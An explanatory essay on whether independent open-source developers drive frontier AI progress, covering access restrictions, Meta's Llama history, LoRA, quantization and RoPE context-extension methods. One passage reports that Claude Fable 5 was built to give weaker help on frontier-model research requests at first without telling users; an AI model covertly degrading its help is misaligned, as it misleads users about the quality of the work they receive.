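# Do independent open-source experimenters drive frontier AI progress, and would restricting access to frontier models slow it?

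## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge collections of text and write text and computer code on request. A few companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable ones. They keep their best models on their own servers and decide who may use them. Hobbyists, volunteer groups, university researchers, and smaller companies that let anyone download their models also work on AI. Governments and the frontier labs now limit who may use certain models and for what, so how much these outsiders contribute to the best models has become a policy question.

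Opponents of restricting access to frontier models tend to make two claims. The first is that independent experimenters (people or volunteer groups who work on models outside a frontier lab and without its computing budget) find improvements that the labs then adopt and sell, so shutting them out would slow the whole field. A Google memo that leaked in 2023 did a lot to spread this idea. The second claim is that restrictions hurt these experimenters while Chinese labs advance anyway.

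Both claims appear in the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* of July 2026. The organisation, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argued that "improvements flow in every direction", with developers in Boston refining a technique from Beijing and others deploying it in Bangalore within weeks. It wrote that if American developers were cut off, the exchange would "simply continue without them". It was referring to restrictions the US administration was considering on American access to downloadable models, especially Chinese ones. An argument against those restrictions doesn't automatically apply to an American lab closing its own service to outsiders.

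The same month, more than 200 companies and groups signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that praises downloadable models partly because a broad community can improve them. OpenAI and Google are among the signatories, but Anthropic is not. The signatories expect this community to improve downloadable models, which leaves open whether any of the improvements reach GPT or Gemini.

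### The argument as a chain

To get from "outsiders tinker with models" to "restricting frontier models slows frontier progress", five things have to hold:

1. People outside the frontier labs experiment with models.
2. Some of what they find is useful.
3. Frontier labs adopt it.
4. The labs would not have found it as soon on their own.
5. The outsiders needed access to frontier models to find it.

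Each of these can fail while the others hold.

There is little doubt that developers experiment with open models. By August 2025 they had shared 140,000 variants of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

It is less clear how useful this work is to frontier labs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It found that three groups that mostly convert other people's models into more efficient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These conversions help someone with one graphics card, but they don't by themselves give a frontier lab anything new. The median model downloaded in 2025 also had only about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model),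 while Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, has a trillion. A technique that improves a small model may not help one that large.

Adoption is hard to observe from outside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, notes how little the public knows about how companies develop most of the advanced models. So if a lab doesn't credit an outside source for an idea, that is only weak evidence of where the idea came from. The lab may have taken it from a forum, or its own staff may have had it a year earlier without disclosing it.

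Too little attention goes to whether the labs would have found outsiders' techniques themselves. If an outsider posts a technique in March that a lab's own team would have found in May, the outsider has saved the lab two months on that technique, however much credit they deserve for it. The labs also put a lot of effort into finding new techniques. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, looked at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). It found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of what each company spent on research and development compute, meaning the amount of calculation available for experiments, training and serving. Much of the rest goes to experiments.

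Only some kinds of work require access to a frontier model. Closing every frontier model would not stop someone from finding a better training rule on a small model at home, but a person who writes software that guides a rented frontier model through a long task depends on access to that model.

### How companies make a large model, and where an outside idea can get in

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies set the weights in two main stages and then run the model for users.

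In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text. The model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm called an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An outsider can contribute a better optimizer, a better filter for the data or a change to the model's internal design, and test it cheaply on a small model, but only an organisation with the chips can show that it works at full size.

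Post-training turns the raw model into one people want to use. Developers train it further on worked examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. The report describes this stage as needing a moderate amount of compute and a great deal of labour, which leaves more room for people who have time but no data centre. A volunteer can assemble a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers, or test a new reward on a downloaded model.

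The next stage is serving, which means running the finished model. Ideas here include quantization (storing the weights as less precise numbers so that they take up less memory) and ways to let a model read longer documents. Other ideas don't change the weights at all, such as well-built prompts and "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and check its work. Experimenters need only rented access to a model to work on prompts and scaffolding.

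According to the same report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data. This seems to strengthen the case for outsiders, because the later stages are cheaper to enter. But it does so only to a limited extent, since the reinforcement learning behind the best reasoning models also runs at large scale.

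### Four groups that people mix up

The first claim is about independent experimenters. University researchers are a separate group, with salaries, students and some shared computing. Open-weight companies, such as DeepSeek, train models and publish the weights; they have professional staff and their own chips. Frontier labs train models at or near the highest capability of the time. A company can belong to two of these groups, as OpenAI does when it publishes the weights of a smaller model. Most leading Chinese labs are also follower labs, meaning their best models trail the frontier and they usually have much less compute.

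Evidence about one group is often used to support a claim about another. The Open Source Initiative opens its case with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which "researchers" shared openly. Those researchers worked at Google, so the example shows that a rich lab's openness helped everyone else. That is a good argument for openness, but it has almost nothing to do with hobbyists. DeepSeek's training methods are similarly weak evidence about hobbyists, because they came from a company with a large research staff.

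Download figures also don't measure influence on frontier labs. Longpre and colleagues found that models from unaffiliated users rose from 17% of Hugging Face downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while the share from companies fell from 70% to 37% and the share from universities stayed at around 9%. This is a large change in who supplies the open ecosystem, but a frontier lab can ignore a model that millions download or copy an idea from one that almost nobody does. An unaffiliated account can also belong to a student or to an engineer at a large company.

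The entrepreneur Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, but that the frontier has since outgrown any single university. If so, what academics contributed in the 2010s is a poor guide to what they, let alone hobbyists, contribute now.

### Downloading a model, renting one, and the ways to restrict either

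Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and change them. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and outsiders send it requests through an interface called an API. Some companies offer access in between, letting customers fine-tune a model through the API without seeing the weights. "Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight" because it also requires the developer to disclose sufficient detail about the training data.

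The practical difference is that the owner of an API keeps control of the model and can change it, raise the price or cut a user off at any time. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites can take copies down, which stops casual users, but other copies survive. So if every American lab closed its API, work on already downloaded models would continue. The effect on future open models is less clear, because some developers train theirs partly on the outputs of closed ones, a practice called distillation.

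An access restriction is any limit on who may use a model or for what. The main kinds are these:

- Regional blocks, where a company refuses service to customers in certain countries.
- Identity checks. These can also open doors: Nathan Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, wants labs to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the usual safeguards, and accepts that this means knowing who the customer is.
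- Limits by purpose, most often a contract term that forbids customers to build competing models.
- Price. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering outside agent tools such as OpenClaw under its flat-rate subscriptions and moved them to metered payment, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported. The models stayed available, but running an agent around the clock on $20 a month did not.
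- Staged releases and withdrawals, where a company gives a model to a few users first, or takes it back from everyone.
- Limits on sharing or downloading weights, the only kind here that bears directly on open-weight models.

Anthropic set a limit by purpose when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. According to the technical document for Fable 5, which Willison (2026) quotes at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic added enforcement inside the product by having Fable give weaker help on requests about building frontier language models, at first without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and after a day of angry reactions it made the intervention visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability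 limits on Claude Fable 5*. The small percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because only a tiny share of users do this kind of research.

The reactions Goldman collected include two different complaints. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, expected Anthropic to keep using its top model for its own research, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Konwinski also assumes the frontier will advance and asks who gets to take part. If Howard and Konwinski are right, the restriction may still be unfair or dangerous, but it does not stop frontier progress.

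### Improving is not the same as keeping pace

The second claim is that Chinese labs will advance regardless. The weak reading is that they will keep improving, which is close to certain but would be true even if they were falling further behind. The strong reading is that they will keep pace, meaning that their lag (the time they take to match a capability level that a frontier model has already reached) will stay the same or shrink.

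The measured lag between open and closed models depends on the benchmarks used. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average on its combined index of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, so the estimate from private tests is probably more accurate.

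Leaders of Chinese labs have been cautious about the strong reading. At a conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%, and Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Executives there blamed limited computing capacity and US chip export controls for the gap. Overtaking US labs is harder than keeping pace with them, so Lin's estimate is consistent with a steady lag of a few months.

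There is also some tension between the two claims. If outsiders cannot do useful work without access to American frontier models, then denying Chinese labs that access ought to slow them down. If those labs advance just as well without it, perhaps access matters less than the first claim assumes. Both claims could be true if Chinese labs can train large models of their own and hobbyists can't. That is plausible, but it would make compute the deciding factor.

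### The view that compute decides

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes roughly that position. It considers how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute could compete. The lab could invent better methods faster, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs. Only inventing better methods could put it ahead of the leaders, and the essay finds no reason to expect labs with less compute to be better at this, since testing ideas takes compute too. It concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier and that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap.

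This argument is about who leads, and it doesn't settle how fast the frontier moves. If every lab adopts an outside idea, all their models improve but their ranking stays the same. Even by the essay's account, rich labs copy poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their models.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much training compute, progress shared across the field, developers' own methods and factors specific to each model contributed to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the top models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Over the period, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 (about 0.9 orders of magnitude), while the compute used to train the top model grew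 by a factor of almost 5,000 (about 3.7 orders of magnitude). Shared progress includes ideas from frontier labs and universities, so independent experimenters can account for only part of it.

The estimate has several weaknesses. It stops in March 2025, relies mainly on one test (though a hard mathematics test gave similar results), and attributes to compute any gains from techniques that made very large training runs workable. Mertens and colleagues may also be counting outside ideas as a developer's own methods, if some labs adopted those ideas before others.

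The pattern in the same data is different below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. A technique could therefore do little for the most capable model but greatly help a follower lab or someone at home with one graphics card.

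## Meta's Llama models and the outside developers who improved them

Meta should have been the large company best able to turn the work of independent experimenters into better models of its own. It had plenty of compute, and for about three years it let outsiders download its main language models, called Llama. Those outsiders were working on the same design as Meta's engineers, so Meta could use their findings with little adaptation.

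The arrangement began partly by accident. On 24 February 2023 Meta released the first LLaMA, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers only. Someone leaked the weights about a week later, according to the timeline in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, a Google memo published by Patel and Ahmad (2023).

The leaked model could continue a text but had no training in following instructions. On 13 March a Stanford team released Alpaca, a small LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. Eric Wang, a developer, then showed that developers could do the same training on a single gaming graphics card within hours. That month the programmer Georgi Gerganov got LLaMA running on an ordinary MacBook processor with llama.cpp, a program he wrote and gave away.

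### Fitting a 65-billion-parameter model onto one machine

Two techniques made this possible, quantization and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Quantization shrinks the model so that it fits in memory. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, which is two bytes, so the largest LLaMA needs

65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 gigabytes.

That is too much for a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, let alone a laptop. With 4 bits per weight, or half a byte, the figure falls to

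65 billion × 0.5 bytes = 32.5 gigabytes.

Four bits can only distinguish 16 values, so the program has to round. It works through the weights in small blocks, say 32 at a time. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.70. The program sets a step size of 0.10 for that block and replaces each weight with the nearest whole number of steps. A weight of 0.23 becomes 2. To use the weight, the program multiplies 2 by 0.10 and gets 0.20, which is slightly wrong but usually close enough. Storing one 16-bit step size per block adds half a bit per weight, so the total is nearer 37 gigabytes. A well-equipped MacBook can hold that. The smaller model also runs faster, because the program has to read the weights from memory to produce each word.

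Fine-tuning a model takes far more memory than running it. For every weight, ordinary training also stores a gradient (which way to adjust the weight) and some running averages for the optimizer. The total is roughly 12 bytes per weight, or 780 gigabytes for the 65-billion-parameter model.

LoRA avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. A typical weight matrix in the largest LLaMA is 8,192 by 8,192, or about 67 million numbers. LoRA writes the change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices, one 8,192 by 8 and the other 8 by 8,192, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, 1/512 as many as the full matrix. This works if the changes needed for a new task are simple enough to express this way, and in fine-tuning they often are. After training, the developer can add the product to the original matrix, so the model runs no slower, or share the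 add-on as a small file.

QLoRA, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington published in May 2023, keeps the model's frozen weights at 4 bits and trains 16-bit LoRA add-ons on top of them. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on one professional graphics card.

Few of the inventors were hobbyists. Microsoft researchers published LoRA in 2021, and QLoRA and Alpaca came from universities. Gerganov and Wang came closest to being independent experimenters, but neither invented the underlying method. Within days of the leak, they made it work on hardware that people already owned. That was valuable, but it is a different kind of contribution from discovering how to make a model more capable.

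### The "no moat" memo and its predictions

Fortune (2023) identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, who had circulated it inside the company in early April. Sernau thought Google and OpenAI were both losing to open source. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

Sernau's main argument was about speed. A LoRA add-on cost about $100 and took less than a day to train, so almost anyone with an idea could try it. The add-ons also stack, so one person can teach the model to follow instructions, another can add dialogue, and a third can add tool use. A company that retrains a giant model from scratch loses these improvements. He expected the accumulated small improvements to eventually outweigh the advantage of size.

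On this basis, he predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good, and that open alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its stance. He therefore recommended that Google publish some small models and learn from what people did with them. He saw Meta as the one clear winner, since it had "garnered an entire planet's worth of free labor" and could put the results straight into its products.

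TechYes reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, believed the memo was genuine but rejected its conclusions. Patel and Ahmad also disagreed with the memo when they published it.

Sernau's weak point was his evidence that open models had nearly caught up. He cited Vicuna, a LLaMA variant whose developers had used GPT-4 to judge its answers, a method he himself called suspect. He also cited Koala, a Berkeley model. In a comparison with ChatGPT, people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Both teams had trained their models on ChatGPT conversations, and the judges rated how good the answers looked.

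Within weeks, several of Koala's developers published a much tougher test. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, and standard benchmarks measured the models' factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving.

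The crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On the benchmarks, though, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. They reproduced ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Adding more imitation data barely helped, while starting from a larger base model helped a lot. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain most from building better base models, which is the expensive part of model development.

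This is strong evidence against Sernau's claim that the gap had almost closed. It doesn't show that outside work was useless, since the study tested one recipe, on models no larger than 13 billion parameters, and provided no evidence against llama.cpp or LoRA as tools. Imitating a model for one narrow task also worked fairly well.

Sernau's forecasts have had mixed results. Google did start publishing small models, the Gemma series. But OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed and had still become the clear leaders by August 2026, according to Griffin and Wagner in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. Small models did become very good, though often because a company with a big model used it to train them.

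### What Zuckerberg expected to get back

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a version of Sernau's argument about Meta before the memo leaked. In April 2023 he told investors that if Meta helped create an open ecosystem, much of the industry would standardise on its tools and "help improve them further". Other companies' work would then fit easily into Meta's products and keep them at the leading edge, he said (Rev, *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023).

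He gave a fuller account in February 2024, on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). His short version began with "open sourcing improves our models", but the details he gave were more modest. He said community feedback and scrutiny make software safer, more secure and cheaper to run. He expected that an industry standard would make it easier to bring outside innovations into Meta's products, and that researchers would rather work somewhere that publishes. He also thought Meta was giving little away, because its advantage lay in its data and apps.

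These reasons do not include outsiders making Llama smarter. When Zuckerberg listed what would make Meta a leader in AI, he put compute first. Meta expected to have the equivalent of about 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of that year.

Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, added a defensive motive. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as he felt it had depended on Apple's for its phone apps. To avoid that, he argued, Meta needed an ecosystem of tools, efficiency improvements and chips tuned to run Llama, which would not form if only Meta used the model. He added that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing them cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that he also expected the wider community to help improve Meta's models.

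### What came back

Documented cases of outside work returning to Meta do exist, and nearly all of them concern running or adapting models cheaply.

An early example dates from October 2024, when Meta released compressed versions of its smallest Llama 3.2 models, which have 1 and 3 billion parameters. Meta used LoRA add-ons to recover accuracy lost to quantization, much as QLoRA's users had been doing. It reported that the compressed models were on average 56% smaller and ran two to four times as fast.

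The clearest case is from August 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta supplied its own quantized files for llama.cpp the same day, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* gives the commands for running them. Meta has hundreds of thousands of chips, yet it now prepares its releases for a program that one developer started in March 2023. Hugging Face also estimates that fine-tuning Glimmer with LoRA takes one H100, while adjusting all its weights takes eight.

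Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* quotes a passage in which Meta's researchers also credit the open source community with showing that well-trained small models can approach frontier performance on targeted tasks. Meta was acknowledging an influence on what it chose to build, but it didn't name a technique it took, and "the open source community" could easily include Alibaba and Google. Google's influence is easier to see in Muse Glimmer, whose design Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* calls "Gemma-like".

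Meta also contributes to outside developers' projects. When it released a larger open model in October 2026, it added new low-level code to SGLang, a widely used model-serving program started by university researchers. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports Meta's own figures, in which individual operations ran up to 3.95 times as fast but the whole system gained 3% on the AMD chip for which Meta gave a system-wide result. Community optimisations also call for caution, since making one component much faster may reduce electricity costs only slightly.

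Meta would surely have had low-precision (quantized) models without the hobbyists. Dettmers and Meta researchers published a method for running large models at 8 bits in 2022, before the first Llama was released. But without the hobbyists, Meta probably would not have had a program as popular as llama.cpp, or thousands of people testing its models on many kinds of home computers.

### The retreat to closed models, and a partial return

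Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it disappointed many developers, although by Zuckerberg's logic Llama should have kept improving relative to its closed rivals. Meta had entered a popular public ranking with a specially tuned version that differed from the one people could download. Critics also alleged that the training data contained benchmark answers, which Meta denied.

In response, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and made its co-founder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta also offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This spending counts against the recruiting benefit that Zuckerberg had described. Openness may well have attracted researchers in 2023, but by 2025 it was not enough to attract the ones Meta wanted most.

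Zuckerberg also sounded more cautious about open source in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025). Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed dropping Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed one.

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark and kept its weights private. At first it offered the API only to selected partners, which made the model more closed than its rivals' paid services, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. In a statement quoted by crypto.news, Alexandr Wang said that Meta had rebuilt its AI systems "from scratch" over nine months, with a new architecture and new data pipelines. If that is roughly accurate, Meta discarded much of the shared base that outsiders had spent three years working on. A Meta executive said the rebuilt model was competitive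 but not a new state of the art, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026).

The retreat ended after about four months, when Meta released Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence on 10 August. Alongside it, Zuckerberg published a long essay arguing against leaving advanced AI to a few companies or governments. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports his arguments about the balance of power and competition with China. Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* adds his warning that restricting open models would give Chinese developers an advantage. These arguments differ from the 2024 pitch to investors, which was about what Meta itself would gain.

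On 15 October Meta released downloadable weights for Muse Spark. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta called it the most capable open-weight model from an American company. It scored 76.4 on a programming test where Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 85, but it did better on a test of tool use, according to عرب 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Meta kept the stronger Muse Wonder models available only through its API.

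Meta no longer debates internally whether its models should be open or closed. It now gives away good models and sells access to its best ones, which it keeps closed.

### Did any of it move the frontier?

Judging by Meta's own models, independent open-source experimenters probably do little to drive frontier progress. In its October 2026 results, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg calling Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". He had used similar words in 2024, when he described Llama 3.1 as the first frontier-level open model, so the label is partly marketing. Still, by his latest account, free work from outside developers had been available to Meta for three years by the time it reached the frontier. It got there with a closed model, after a rebuild and a hiring spree, in a year when it planned to invest $135 to $145 billion, largely in data centres and chips.

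The Llama case also suggests that compute does not decide everything. Meta had far more compute than most of its competitors and still trailed them with Llama 4. It had the money and chips but did not make the right research decisions, and outside developers did not supply those either.

Meta may be the wrong place to look for the benefit, because a technique can help OpenAI or Google without helping the company that published the weights. Sernau, a Google engineer, told colleagues to pay more attention to LoRA, and reducing the compute needed for fine-tuning and serving frees up chips for other experiments at any lab. But a lab with its own efficiency team would probably have found many of the same savings.

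Llama's effects below the frontier are much larger. It gave independent experimenters a capable model to work on, and it gave follower labs, including Chinese ones, a design to copy. If Meta had kept the first weights secret, other open models would have filled some of the gap. Within a month of the leak, the chip company Cerebras released a family of models it had trained from scratch. But experimenters would have lost time and a common platform.

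Gerganov could have written llama.cpp even if every commercial API had been closed. But the developers of Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala relied on text from OpenAI's models, and the imitation study showed that these projects had achieved less than it seemed. A better candidate for an outside idea that changed what the model itself could do is a technique hobbyists shared for making Llama read longer texts.

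## Longer context windows, from forum posts to frontier models

The first LLaMA could process 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 English words. Developers call this limit the context window, and a long conversation or a medium-sized program quickly exceeds it. In the summer of 2023, a few people on Reddit and GitHub found a way to extend the window of an already trained model with little extra computation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI later used their method in their own models, so this is a rare case where anyone can trace an idea from a forum post to a frontier lab's documentation.

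### How a model keeps track of word order

A transformer relates tokens (words or parts of words) to each other through attention. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and a list called a key for each earlier token. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The higher this score, the more the earlier token influences the current one. This calculation doesn't depend on word order, so the developer has to add information about position.

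Rotary position embedding (RoPE) does this by rotation. It splits each query and key of d numbers into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. For a token at position m, it turns the arrow of pair i through the angle

m × θ_i, where θ_i = b^(−2i/d).

Here i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and the base b is normally 10,000. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, the angle between their arrows changes by (m − n) × θ_i. The score therefore depends on how far apart the two tokens are, wherever they fall in the text.

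In LLaMA, d is 128, which gives 64 pairs turning at very different speeds. Pair 0 turns 57 degrees per token and completes a circle about every 6 tokens, while pair 63 takes about 54,000. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring words, and the slow ones help place words that are far apart.

The slow pairs cause trouble in long texts. Over a 2,048-token training text, pair 63 turns only about 14 degrees, and 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a circle. At position 4,000, those 23 reach angles that never occurred in training, and the model's predictions collapse. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Perplexity rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096.

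### EleutherAI spreads a Chinese idea

Jianlin Su, a researcher at the Shenzhen company Zhuiyi Technology, developed RoPE in a series of Chinese blog posts in early 2021. An English paper, *RoFormer* by Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), followed on 20 April, the same day that EleutherAI, a volunteer group, posted its own explanation in English. The group had formed on the chat platform Discord in July 2020 to build a public equivalent of GPT-3. Its early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* by Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022).

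EleutherAI's volunteers wrote in *Rotary Embeddings* that RoPE had caught on in some Chinese research circles and that they wanted more people to know about it. They also supplied working code and tests. In a model of about 1.4 billion parameters, training converged about 30% faster with RoPE than with the method GPT-3 used, and 10 to 20% faster than with the method in Google's T5. RoPE added 1 to 3% overhead. The training runs were short, at about 8 billion tokens, so they are weak evidence of how large the gain would be in a frontier model.

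EleutherAI used RoPE in its GPT-J and GPT-NeoX models, and Google used it in PaLM. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA acknowledges the volunteer group's work by labelling its rotary embeddings "GPTNeo", after EleutherAI's model family. By April 2026, researchers at Huawei and Nanyang Technological University were calling RoPE a core component of transformers for language, images and 3D data (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*).

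The volunteers noticed RoPE early, checked that it worked in GPT-style models and made it easy to copy, but they did not invent it. Since the paper was already available in English, larger labs would probably have adopted it without them, perhaps some months later. EleutherAI also depended on other people's hardware. Phang and colleagues thank several donors of computing time and money, including Google's TPU Research Cloud.

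### A hobbyist and Meta find the same fix

In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev was fine-tuning a LLaMA model called SuperHOT and posting notes on what worked. One note explained how to extend the window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. If L is the original window, L′ the new one and s = L′/L, the fix is to replace each position m with

m/s.

For a fourfold extension, the token at position 8,000 gets the angles of position 2,000, and the next token gets those of position 2,000.25. Training included no fractional positions, but 2,000.25 lies between two positions that it did include, and every angle stays within the trained range.

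On 27 June Meta researchers published the same formula and called it position interpolation. Chen and colleagues wrote that they had learned of kaiokendev's post just before their release. By then they had extended the context windows of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters to as many as 32,768 tokens, using 32 to 128 data-centre chips. Experiments that large take time to plan and run, so Meta's team almost certainly had the idea before the hobbyist's version began to circulate.

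In Meta's tests, ordinary fine-tuning on longer texts barely extended the usable window, from 2,048 tokens to 2,560 after more than 10,000 training steps. With position interpolation, the 7-billion-parameter model needed only 200 steps to predict long texts better than the original had predicted short ones. Chen and colleagues also argued mathematically that squeezing positions into the trained range is safer than running past its end. Their upper bound on the attention score for positions interpolated between trained ones was about 600 times smaller than the known bound for positions outside the range.

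People on Reddit and GitHub had found that kaiokendev's version worked with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, so they didn't need Meta's hardware. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Work on a paper*, another developer, emozilla, offered to write up the idea with kaiokendev and promised not to publish without naming kaiokendev as an author.

### The lunchtime formula

Position interpolation slows every pair by the same factor. In a fourfold extension, pair 0 turns by 14 degrees per token instead of 57, so adjacent words become harder to tell apart. Within days of Meta's paper, a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed a way around this in *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a concept from the theory of how networks learn. According to that theory, networks struggle to learn fine detail when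 their inputs contain no fast-changing components, and position interpolation slows those components.

The proposal leaves the positions alone and raises the base:

b′ = b × s^(d/(d − 2)).

For a fourfold extension with d = 128, this gives

b′ = 10,000 × 4^(128/126) ≈ 40,900.

With this exponent, pair 0 keeps its original speed, the slowest pair slows by exactly a factor of four, and the pairs in between slow by intermediate amounts. bloc97 needed to change only three lines of code, and reported that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA could then handle 4,096 tokens with no further training and little loss of accuracy. bloc97 had "derived this formula during lunch" and lacked the time and resources to test it with fine-tuning. The post credits the people behind SuperHOT and also discusses Meta's paper, so by this point ideas were moving both ways between independent experimenters and Meta's researchers.

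The missing test mattered because some fairly slow pairs don't slow down enough under the new base. Pair 45, for example, slows by a factor of only 2.7, so at position 8,192 it reaches the angle that originally belonged to position 3,043, well outside the trained range. EleutherAI later wrote that the NTK-aware method beat position interpolation on models without fine-tuning but lost to it after fine-tuning.

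### What YaRN adds

A better version, YaRN ("Yet another RoPE extensioN method"), was out by 31 August. Its two lead authors were Bowen Peng (bloc97) and Jeffrey Quesnelle (emozilla), both now working at the open-model group Nous Research. The other authors were Honglu Fan, of EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, and Enrico Shippole. The paper cites kaiokendev's original post, but kaiokendev was not an author.

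Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, sort the pairs by how many full circles, r, each completes within the original window. For Llama models, they leave a pair alone if r is above 32 and slow it by the full factor s if r is below 1. In between they blend the two speeds:

θ′ = (1 − γ) × θ/s + γ × θ, where γ = (r − 1)/31.

The table shows how much each method slows four of LLaMA's pairs in a fourfold extension from 2,048 tokens.

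| Pair | Tokens per circle, originally | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 628 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 4 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

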